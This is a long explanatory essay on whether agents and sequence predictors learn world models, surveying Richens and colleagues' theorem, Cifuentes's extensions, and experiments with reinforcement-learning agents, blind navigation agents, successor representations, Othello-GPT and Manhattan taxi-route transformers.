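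The agent may fall short of the best possible policy, within a limit set by its failure rate $\delta$. For every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time.

These assumptions concern only the agent's performance, whereas Savage's theorem required the agent's preferences to be consistent. Richens and colleagues note that a theorem like Savage's can assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs need not resemble the world at all. They measure competence by success in the real environment, so their measure can reveal the real probabilities.

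### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a move right from room 3 succeeds, but can only give the corridor robot goals and watch its first action. The experimenter offers the robot a choice of two tasks, both of which require it to go to room 3 ten times and try to move right each time. The robot chooses the "low" task by moving right as its first action, and completes it if at most $k$ of the ten attempts succeed. It chooses the "high" task by waiting first, and completes it if more than $k$ attempts succeed.

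The high task is almost certain to succeed when $k$ is 0 and impossible when $k$ is 10, so a competent robot switches to the low task somewhere in between. With the true success rate of 0.8, the chance of more than seven successes is 0.68 and the chance of more than eight is 0.38, so an optimal robot first prefers the low task at $k = 8$. If the wheels slipped two times in five, it would switch at $k = 6$. The switch comes at the median number of successes, so dividing that $k$ by ten estimates the success rate. The experimenter can recover the whole dynamics by repeating this for all 75 combinations of room, move and resulting room.

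A less competent robot may pick the worse task when the two are close. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch only at 8 or 9. A longer series of attempts reduces this uncertainty and makes the goal deeper. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for moving right from room 3 and one for the result, so ten attempts plus the opening move make a goal of depth 21.

From choices of this kind, Richens and colleagues derive a bound on the error of the recovered probability $\hat P$:

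$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

| True probability $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Goal depth $n$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

The bound is useless at depth 2, because guessing one half is never off by more than 0.5, but it is informative by depth 51. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, must encode the dynamics fairly accurately if it maintains that failure rate at depth 501. The bound is loose for very good agents. An optimal agent at depth 51 switches at the median number of successes in 25 attempts, which is always within one success of the average, so the actual error is at most 0.04.

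But for a transition that happens only one time in a hundred, an error of 0.02 is twice the probability itself. In 25 attempts such a transition most likely never happens, so an optimal agent makes the same choices as it would if the transition were impossible. With this type of goal, its choices in the two cases start to differ only at 69 attempts, or depth 139. Richens and colleagues accept that agents need not learn such transitions, and describe the models agents must learn as relatively sparse. This limits what we can infer from an agent's competence, because some rare events matter a great deal.

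### Immediate goals, and distant ones

A separate theorem in the same paper shows that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal even though its policy places no limits on any transition probability. The agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of target states. In a corridor where every button drives the same motor, for example, all actions have the same effect, so every list is optimal however often the wheels slip. The slip rate therefore can't be inferred from the list.

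The agent may still know something about its world. Its list ranks the actions, so we can tell, for example, that moving right is at least as likely as moving left to lead from room 3 to room 4. A network could also learn the exact probabilities even though it doesn't need them. The theorem shows only that success at immediate goals is no evidence of a model in the numerical sense.

A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals it contains, not the number of steps needed to reach it. "Eventually reach room 4" has depth 1 even if the corridor has a thousand rooms. The bound doesn't apply at depth 1, where it would divide by zero, and the theorem about immediate goals covers only the next step. Reaching room 4 requires no knowledge of the dynamics, because with no deadline, a robot that moves at random will eventually reach every room with probability 1. The painted-number table gets the robot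 to room 4 much faster. So an agent can reach one very distant goal without a world model, but it needs a model to be competent across many goals, including some that depend on how often things happen.

### An experiment on agents that already had models

Richens and colleagues also tested whether their method works when an agent breaks the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. Their agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The researchers then used a simplified version of the algorithm to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

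With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Raising the maximum depth to 600 reduced these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031, probably because accuracy was now limited by how much the agents had learned. In 500 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about five times on average, and testing it on deeper goals can't recover probabilities it never learned.

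Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked well as long as an agent did well on average. This is useful because real agents are also likely to do well on average but fail at some goals.

But the experiment does not show that a world model emerges from training on goals. According to the paper's appendix, each agent was model-based. It estimated the transition function from its random walk and used that estimate to work out the best policy for each goal. The extraction algorithm had no access to the estimate, so this was a fair test of extraction. Testing for emergence would require agents with no built-in method for estimating transitions, trained only to achieve goals.

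### Randomness, blindness and simpler goals

The original proof assumes that the agent makes a definite choice and can see where it is. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that chooses partly at random must still encode the dynamics if its failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because exactly one of "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" will turn out true. An agent that picks between them by tossing a fair coin therefore succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best policy, but its choices carry no information about the dynamics. Below that limit, the probabilities can be estimated from the agent's choices, though less precisely than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For $P = 0.5$, 25 attempts and no failures, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.18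 with randomising and 0.10 without.

The result also holds when the agent can't see the state properly, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals refer to the true rooms and have no deadline, so a blind robot can wander at random and will enter room 3 and move right as often as the task requires, without ever knowing that it has done so. It only has to make the right opening choice between the low task and the high task. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if the agent received a penalty for taking longer.

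Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The low task covers the huge number of possible orders of successes and failures with at most $k$ successes. Cifuentes replaces it with choices between just two sequences, such as a run of successes and a run of failures. In the corridor, a robot might choose between succeeding seven times in a row and failing once. If its success rate is 0.8, seven successes have a probability of 0.21 and one failure has a probability of 0.20, so it should choose the successes. Eight successes have a probability of only 0.17, so if the run is that long, it should choose the failure. These two choices show that the success rate is between 0.79 and 0.82.

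### Do the goals assume the answer?

Cifuentes's explanation of the blind robot leads to an objection. After the agent's opening choice, wandering at random works as well as anything else, so each of these goals tests only whether the agent knows one probability in the transition function. Requiring the agent to choose correctly for all of them therefore already requires it to know the transition function.

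Richens and colleagues can reasonably reply that they define competence over all goals up to a given depth, and that the proof merely uses some that are easy to analyse. An agent that failed at these would not be general in their sense. They also expect many other sets of tasks to work, and Cifuentes's simpler goals support this. Real tasks that no one designed to expose a probability often include the same sort of choice. The maintenance robot, for example, has to compare the chance of a successful repair with the chance of finding an engineer.

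Under this reply, the theorem still holds but applies more narrowly. An agent must encode the odds if its tasks require it to compare them finely enough, but whether a particular agent has faced such tasks is an empirical question. An agent trained to walk, grasp objects and avoid walls may do all three well without having to choose between seven successes and one failure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without explicit representations because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to this idea. It is a good answer for agents that can pursue any goal they are given, but it doesn't apply to a robot with a fixed set of habits.

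### Changed environments demand more

In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal world model, one that represents which variables influence which others.

An agent needs to know strictly more to adapt to changes in its world than to pursue new goals in it. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer in room 5 usually come on together when a robot arrives. To plan for any goal, the robot only needs to know how often each combination occurs, and those frequencies could be the same whichever device triggers the other. But to predict whether the buzzer will still sound after someone removes the lamp, the robot must know which one is the trigger. So an agent could have a perfect transition function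 for the world it learned in and still fail after a small change to that world, because the function doesn't specify what causes what.

### What follows for the order

The error bound falls smoothly as goal depth rises, with no threshold at which an agent starts to need a world model. If the agent never fails, a probability of 0.5 could be off by as much as 0.35 at depth 5, but by at most 0.10 at depth 51. This fits an incremental account, in which an agent could start with a crude model and refine it as it takes on deeper goals. Richens and colleagues also suggest that their theorem reveals a mechanism by which world models could emerge in training. They think it could explain how such models arose in nature without special pressures like social complexity, too. But a proof of what a competent agent must contain doesn't show how an agent becomes competent, or that training will make it competent.

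The proof also does not show that an agent learns the model before it learns to reach distant goals. A network might learn a separate response to each goal, and the dynamics would then be recoverable only once it had learned enough of them.

An agent's separate responses can together amount to a world model even if the agent does no planning. A corridor robot could store, for each combination of room, move and result, the value of $k$ at which to switch tasks. It could then handle all the ten-attempt goals by looking up the number, without predicting or comparing anything. The 75 stored numbers would still give the transition probabilities, rounded to about the nearest tenth.

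A lookup table for every possible goal would be impractically large, because Cifuentes's formula gives the five-room corridor more than $10^{18}$ goals of depth 2 with only two alternatives. An agent that handles them all must have some compact procedure, and planning is the obvious candidate. But this argument rests on limited memory, like those in the previous section, and does not follow from the theorem.

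The extraction method is also poorly suited to finding a stage where an agent models its world but can't yet plan, because it detects only knowledge that affects the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a network learned to predict its world before it could use its predictions to choose. Researchers who applied the method to successive checkpoints of that network would see the model and the competence appear together, even though the network could already predict its world at earlier checkpoints.

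## What use is a partial world model to an agent that does not plan?

The corridor's tracker and monitor suggest two uses for a partial world model without planning, and experiments with trained networks show whether training produces anything similar. In some of these experiments the network learned about its world from reward alone, and in others the researchers added a prediction task and the agent did better for it. (Networks trained only to predict, with nothing to do in the world, are a separate case.)

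### Filling in what the agent can't see

Brains acquired their world models through competition for survival, without being trained directly on prediction. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) tried to get the same result by withholding most of an agent's observations. At each time step, the agent receives a real observation with probability $p$. Otherwise, a second network generates a substitute from the previous observation and the last action. The previous observation may itself be a substitute, so errors build up until a real one arrives and resets the network. The policy can't tell whether an observation is real. The researchers trained the policy and the second network together on the task reward, with no reward for accurate predictions.

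In one task, the agent has to swing up a pole that hangs from a cart on a track, then keep it upright. The agent could still do this with $p$ at 10%, when it saw one frame in ten. At 5%, it succeeded half the time.

To test how accurate the second network had become, Freeman and colleagues trained a new policy entirely on its output, then moved the policy to the real cart. The most useful networks came from agents that had seen roughly 3–5% of frames. Even the best of these policies balanced the real pole only briefly after swinging it up, and in one learned model the pole came to rest at a tilt. When $p$ was higher, the second network never learned the dynamics, because the policy could manage without them. The researchers also trained a network of the same size explicitly to predict the next observation. To their surprise, it was less useful for training policies than the networks that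 had learned from reward, although this advantage disappeared when they made the explicit predictor ten times wider.

The model's errors were mostly in states where the pole was nearly upright, and they did little harm there because keeping it balanced is easy. A simple controller that balances a pole under randomly invented dynamics will often balance the real pole too. Swinging the pole up is much harder, and the agent needed predictions to do it.

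The same thing happened in a grid world, where the agent collects apples, avoids fires and sees only a small patch around itself. Predicting the next view mostly means shifting the current one by a square. A typical network learned to do this when the agent moved down or right but not when it moved up or left, and that was enough for the task. In a car-racing game, where the agent could still get around the track with 70% of frames missing, the second network predicted upcoming bends as well as small movements of the car relative to the road. At one point it predicted a bend that wasn't there, until a real frame corrected it.

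This is evidence against Ruthenis's suggestion that a system will tend to learn as many features of its world as possible. These networks learned the parts that affected their reward and got much of the rest wrong.

The experiment's design favored prediction, though. The second network had to produce output in the same format as an observation, and the policy that received it was usually too small to decode anything more complicated. A different version of the grid-world network, with about nine times as many parameters, produced output that nobody could interpret as a prediction, yet its policies did almost as well. That output may have worked more like a code that only the two networks shared. So reward alone can produce a predictor, but only when predicting is the easiest way to make up for a missing observation.

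### Remembering where the walls are

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that have no built-in component for a world model. The agents move through simulated copies of real houses toward a point such as "5 m north, 2 m west". They have no sight or touch, and sense only their position and heading relative to where they started. Each agent is a general-purpose recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

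The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in. Their path efficiency, which compares the shortest path with the agent's own and counts a failure as zero, was 62.9%. A simple hand-written method that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored only 46% on the same measure, even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded. Their performance improved with memory length up to about a thousand steps, in which an agent covers about 89 meters.

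The agents' memory included whether they had just hit something. An agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer that it has hit a wall when it tries to move forward and its position barely changes. A linear probe on the agent's memory identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision, and ten of the network's 3,072 units were enough for 96%. The agent's inference is similar to the corridor monitor's comparison of the expected room with the actual one.

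The memory also held something like a floor plan. Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a map of the open floor near the agent's path, using only the agent's final memory. They scored each map by dividing the area it shared with the true map by the total area covered by either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when they used the memory of an untrained agent that they had led along the same routes. Some of the detail must have come from the map-drawing network, which had learned what houses usually look like. For instance, if the agent had walked along one wall, the network would often draw a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

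A map that a separate network can draw from an agent's memory might not help the agent navigate. To test this, the researchers borrowed an idea from a 1973 study. In that study, a person carried a chimpanzee around while showing it hidden food, and the chimpanzee later collected the food by shorter routes. The researchers let one agent finish its trip, copied its final memory into a second agent, and sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal. The second agent was 85.0% efficient, compared with 62.9% for the first.

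That comparison somewhat overstates the memory's benefit, because the researchers left out trips on which the first agent had failed. A fairer baseline is a second agent given an empty memory or one from an untrained network. Agents in these conditions scored about 13 points lower than the one given the first agent's memory. The memory was just as useful for the trip back from goal to start. With it, the second agent also cut out detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited.

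In terms of the corridor example, a floor plan is a state estimate, and Li and colleagues regard these maps as close to the kind of world model they define. A further experiment showed some sign of dynamics as well. A second agent received the memory but no position readings, and it could still often complete trips of up to five meters, which required keeping track of where its own moves had taken it.

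The maps appeared only under certain conditions. When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly perfect routes there but failed every time in a new house. It had no need to work out a layout that never changed. For agents with a depth camera, maps drawn from their memories were slightly worse than maps from an untrained network on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on another measure. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that networks build maps only when the task has no easier solution. This fits the argument that a state estimate first becomes useful because information is hidden, more than because the agent lacks stored responses.

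### Learning from more than reward

In many tasks reward is rare. An agent that finds one reward every thousand steps learns little about which of its actions were good, but in those steps it could make a thousand predictions about what it will observe next and check each one. Training its network to make these predictions will teach it to detect features of its input, such as the position of a wall, that also help in choosing actions.

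In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) took an existing model-free agent that explores three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view and gave it extra tasks that shared part of its network. In one, the network saw three recent frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. In another, it learned to change the picture as much as possible in each region of the screen. The agent didn't use the reward predictions to choose actions, only to improve the shared features. With the extra tasks, it averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the original agent, and learned about ten times faster. The researchers added several tasks at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from prediction. They also noted that nobody had yet shown that learning a model of the environment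 could help an agent in this way in visually rich settings.

Predicting the environment has since become a common training task for model-free agents, mostly in algorithms tuned to one set of problems. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tested it much more broadly in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, MR.Q, has one network that turns each observation into a list of 512 numbers and another that combines this list with an action. A linear function of the combined list predicts the next observation's numbers, the reward, and whether the episode will end. In training, the agent predicts five steps ahead, using the actions it actually took. Two further networks take the lists as input, and one learns how much reward to expect while the other is the policy.

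The motivation comes from a simplified case in which expected reward is a linear function of the features. The error in the agent's estimate of future reward then has a limit, roughly

$$\text{value error} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max\big(\text{reward error} + w \cdot \text{dynamics error}\big),$$

where $w$ is the largest weight in the linear function and $\gamma$ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. So features that predict the next step well are also good for estimating long-run reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in MR.Q, the errors are multiplied by 100, so this is a loose guarantee. It also doesn't apply to the finished agent. When the researchers put back the assumptions of the simplified case, the agent's performance collapsed.

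They compared MR.Q with two leading model-based agents. TD-MPC2 searches through short sequences of actions before it acts, and DreamerV3 uses its model during training to practice in imagined situations.

| Tasks | Scale | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 walking and running tasks | 1 = an earlier model-free agent | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| 28 robot-control tasks, from body readings | maximum 1,000 | 835 | 783 | 530 |
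| The same 28 tasks, from images | maximum 1,000 | 602 | 492 | 463 |
| 57 Atari games | 1 = human score | 2.54 | not tested | 3.74 |

Only TD-MPC2 plans in Bush and colleagues' sense. DreamerV3 does background planning, and it was the only one to beat MR.Q on any of the four averages, using a network 40 times larger than MR.Q's. Scores also varied a lot between tasks. MR.Q scored 916 to TD-MPC2's 486 at making a simulated dog walk, but TD-MPC2 scored 425 to MR.Q's 251 at making a one-legged robot hop. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are hard to find, MR.Q scored 50 and DreamerV3 scored 1,310.

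Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the features may be a world model's most valuable contribution, even in agents that plan. The table alone can't establish this, because the agents differ in many ways besides planning. A better test is to remove prediction from MR.Q and change nothing else. This lowered the score on the walking and running tasks by 0.56, and on robot control by about 190 points when the agent used body readings and 70 when it used images. Atari scores fell by 0.78 in a shorter training run. Cutting the prediction from five steps to one hardly changed the robots' scores but lowered the Atari score by 0.33.

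There is no equally clean test of planning. Such a test would require adding a search to MR.Q itself. The researchers concede that search might reliably help only on harder problems, such as the board game Go.

### A stored forecast of future visits

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed an arrangement in 1993 that lies between a table of habits and a full model of the dynamics. In this arrangement, the successor representation, an agent stores a forecast for each state of how often it will visit every state from there if it sticks to its current policy. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) gives the definition as a discounted sum:

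$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The agent calculates a state's value by multiplying the forecast visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results.

Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, are in a line, and an agent always walks from A to C and stops there. With a discount of 0.9, its forecast from A is (1, 0.9, 0.81), because it is in A now, will be in B after one step and in C after two. With a reward of 10 in C, A is worth 8.1. If someone moves the reward to B, the agent can value A at 9 as soon as it learns of the change, without simulating the walk or relearning the forecast.

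But suppose someone shuts the door between B and C. A's forecast still includes 0.81 of a visit to C, which is now impossible. The agent corrects each room's forecast by experience, using the forecast of whichever room comes next. When it finds the door shut, it first corrects B's forecast to (0, 1, 0). A's forecast stays wrong until the agent walks from A to B again. An agent that stored the dynamics separately would only have to record that B no longer leads to C, and could then work out A's new forecast without going back there.

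The forecasts do contain some dynamics. A's forecast, minus the current visit, is 0.9 times B's forecast of (0, 1, 0.9), so anyone with the whole table can work out that B comes after A. The table is a partial world model because it contains nothing about moves the agent doesn't make. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) also notes that this is a limitation when a new reward requires a new route. Suppose a fourth room, D, is next to B, and the agent never enters it. If someone puts a reward of 100 there, A should be worth 81, but the agent's estimate doesn't change because A's forecast has no visits to D.

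An agent can partly get around this by storing a separate forecast for each possible first move. In B, it could then tell that moving to D is worth more than its usual move, though it still couldn't tell this from A. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method as combining the low computing requirements of model-free learning with much of the flexibility of a model. Comparing first moves this way is close to planning, but each forecast assumes that the agent will return to its usual moves after the first one, so the agent never puts together a new sequence of actions.

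Experiments with artificial agents have shown the main advantage, which is faster adaptation when rewards change. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022), agents with stored forecasts changed their behavior within a few episodes after a reward was moved, while ordinary model-free agents kept returning to the old location. The agents with forecasts still had to find the reward in its new place before they could adjust.

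People seem to adapt somewhat when the links between states change, which the standard successor representation can't do. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which participants learned chains of states that ended in $10 or $1. Half of them then saw the payoffs change, and the other half saw the links change. Participants adapted better to new payoffs, as expected if they relied on a stored forecast, but they also adapted somewhat to new links. The paper shows that a successor representation with probabilities attached to its forecasts produces the same partial success without replaying past experience, so the result need not be a sign of planning.

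### Showing that an agent uses a model without planning

An experimenter has to show that a trained network holds and uses information about its world, and that it does not compare courses of action. The second is easiest to show when the network is too simple to run a search. In a large recurrent network, the experimenter can only look for plans and fail to find them, which is weaker evidence.

The cart-and-pole agent comes closest to meeting this standard. Its policy has a single hidden layer of ten units. Its second network runs once per step, always on the action the agent has just taken, so no part of the agent compares alternatives. When the agent saw only a tenth of the frames, it had to act on the second network's output the rest of the time. That output was very likely a prediction, because a new policy trained on nothing else learned to swing up a real pole, which it could hardly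 have learned from an arbitrary code. So this trained network predicts without searching, which is what the weakest sense of "before" requires.

The blind agents meet less of the standard. Their memories contain maps, and they fail without memory, but removing the memory removes more than the map. The transplant shows that a second agent can learn to use the map, but it doesn't quite show that the first agent did. A more direct test would be to move one wall in the agent's memory and see whether the agent takes a different route.

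It is also unclear whether these agents plan. Wijmans and colleagues used an agent's memory to predict its future position. Their predictions were better than chance at ten steps ahead, but not much further ahead. The largest errors came when the agent had to turn back. These errors could mean that the agent had no long-range plan, or that it had planned a route and just found it blocked by a wall.

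MR.Q chooses each action by passing the current observation through two networks, without planning or using its predictions. Once training is over, deleting the part that makes those predictions wouldn't change how the agent behaves. The same is true of the reward predictor that Jaderberg and colleagues used. These agents show that learning to predict can be useful to an agent that never plans, although in both cases the researchers decided that the agent should predict.

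## How much of a world does a network learn when it is trained only to predict?

MR.Q learned to predict while also learning to earn reward, but many networks never receive a reward. They take in part of a sequence and assign a probability to each possible next item, and training raises the probability they assign to the actual next item. The first stage of language model training works this way.

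When a network is trained only to predict a sequence, its output doesn't affect the world that produced the sequence, so training can't favor one outcome in that world over another. Any world model the network acquires arises without pressure to reach goals, which makes pure predictors the clearest candidates for modeling without planning, if they model the world at all. The experiments leave little doubt that they track something about the world, but researchers disagree about how complete and coherent what they learn is.

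### Why predicting the next item takes hidden state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts watching partway through has to work out from the digits which of the three steps comes next.

If the first digit is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely to be the explanation, so the machine is now about to print a random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. Continuing like this gives the following probabilities:

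| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The general rule is the corridor tracker's prediction and correction in a single step. If $\eta$ lists the probabilities of the hidden states, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while printing $x$, then after seeing $x$ the new list is

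$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

In three rows of the table, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities for the digit after that differ from row to row. A network that kept only its forecast for the next digit would lose this difference. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could recover the information by rereading the sequence, so it isn't obvious that training would make it keep the full probabilities at every step.

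Shai and colleagues found that a network trained only to predict the next symbol can also represent distinctions that don't affect that prediction. One of their sources repeatedly printed two random bits, followed by a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. A watcher can be in 36 different states of knowledge about this source, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The researchers used linear regression to map the network's activity to the probabilities a watcher should assign to the source's hidden states. Distances between points in the network's activity closely matched distances between these sets of probabilities ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). The match with distances between next-bit forecasts was much weaker (0.31). The close match appeared only when they combined the activity of all the layers. By the last layer, the network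 could discard distinctions that no longer affected its output.

Another source had three hidden states, so each list of probabilities was a point in a triangle whose corners each represented certainty about one state. The correct points form a fractal, and the researchers found the same fractal in a flat slice of the network's 64-dimensional activity. The fractal in the network sharpened gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which probabilities belonged to which inputs, the regression collapsed every point toward the center, so the method doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

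These probabilities are an estimate of the source's state. Updating them correctly also requires the source's dynamics, so those must be somewhere in the network's computation. The regression doesn't show where they are, or whether the network uses the probabilities it encodes.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known test of whether predictors use what they encode is based on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. The record of a game is only a list of squares, so working out a disc's color requires following everything that has happened around it.

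Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists. They represented each move as one of 60 symbols, one per playable square, and gave the network no rules or board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they chose one of the four possible openings and removed every training game that began with it, and the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

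They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer of the network trained on random games. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe's hidden layer alone doesn't explain the low error rate.

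For the causal test, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. On boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These boards are the more convincing test because the network can't have learned a response to them from its training games.

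*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the label of a black disc switches with every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while probes for black and white never got above 75%. Adding a single vector to the activity at each layer could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation, leaving an average of only 0.10 errors in the predicted moves.

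Under the definition that Li and colleagues later proposed, which squares are occupied doesn't count as learned. A square is occupied exactly when its name is on the list, so a linear function can read that straight from the input. The network did have to learn the colors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and report that all of them recovered the board layout, so the result isn't specific to one network.

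The board inside Othello-GPT is an estimate of the game's current state. The nearest thing to dynamics that Nanda and colleagues found is a feature that marks which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting this feature for a disc made the network predict moves as though that disc had not flipped. Counted against the board with the disc unflipped, its errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49 on average. But the feature describes a move already in the network's input. An experimenter could recover much of the game's dynamics by feeding in different moves and reading off the resulting boards, but that doesn't show that the network works out where a move would lead before the move is in its input.

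### One set of rules or many shortcuts

A network can produce the right board without applying the rules of Othello. It might combine many local shortcuts, some of which would always be correct. For example, no one can flip a disc in a corner, so it keeps the color of whoever placed it. Others might work in most games but not all.

Othello-GPT shows signs of such a patchwork. If it always derived legal moves from the board, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the midpoint of the game, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. They suggest that it uses a simpler method late in the game, when more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But changing the board represented in the network's activity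 still changed its predictions in the endgame, so it probably uses both methods at once.

Another sign comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), in which networks trained on Othello moves were trained further to output the board. The boards they produced often had errors, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task. The paper also cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others that describes an Othello network's computations as "bags of heuristics".

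They then tested whether the networks rely on the whole board when they learn a new task. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained transformer was worse at giving different labels to different boards (0.62 against 0.84). Four other types of network improved on the first measure after Othello training but got worse on the second.

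These results are compatible with the near-perfect probes, because the network can represent the board and still draw first on other features for a new task.

A network that relies on shortcuts may still have a world model, since a set of shortcuts that covered every position correctly would qualify as one. But the set may have gaps, and next-move predictions on ordinary games are a poor way to find them.

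### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a variant of Connect Four to show that a high rate of legal moves is poor evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. When the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions without tracking the discs on the board.

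They therefore designed stricter tests and applied them to taxi routes. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training ride gave the starting point, the destination and a list of compass directions. Transformers learned to predict the next direction. One transformer trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks that ended at the destination.

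Vafa and colleagues' compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The possible continuations are identical, so the network should accept the same ones after both routes. Their distinction test uses routes that end in different situations, and checks whether the network finds continuations that are possible after one but not the other. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones.

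| | Shortest paths | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rides | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Legal next turns | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Share of distinguishing continuations found | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
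| Valid routes with 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes, using an algorithm that added a false street only when a route required one. The reconstructed map had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed bridges over neighboring streets. When the researchers instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

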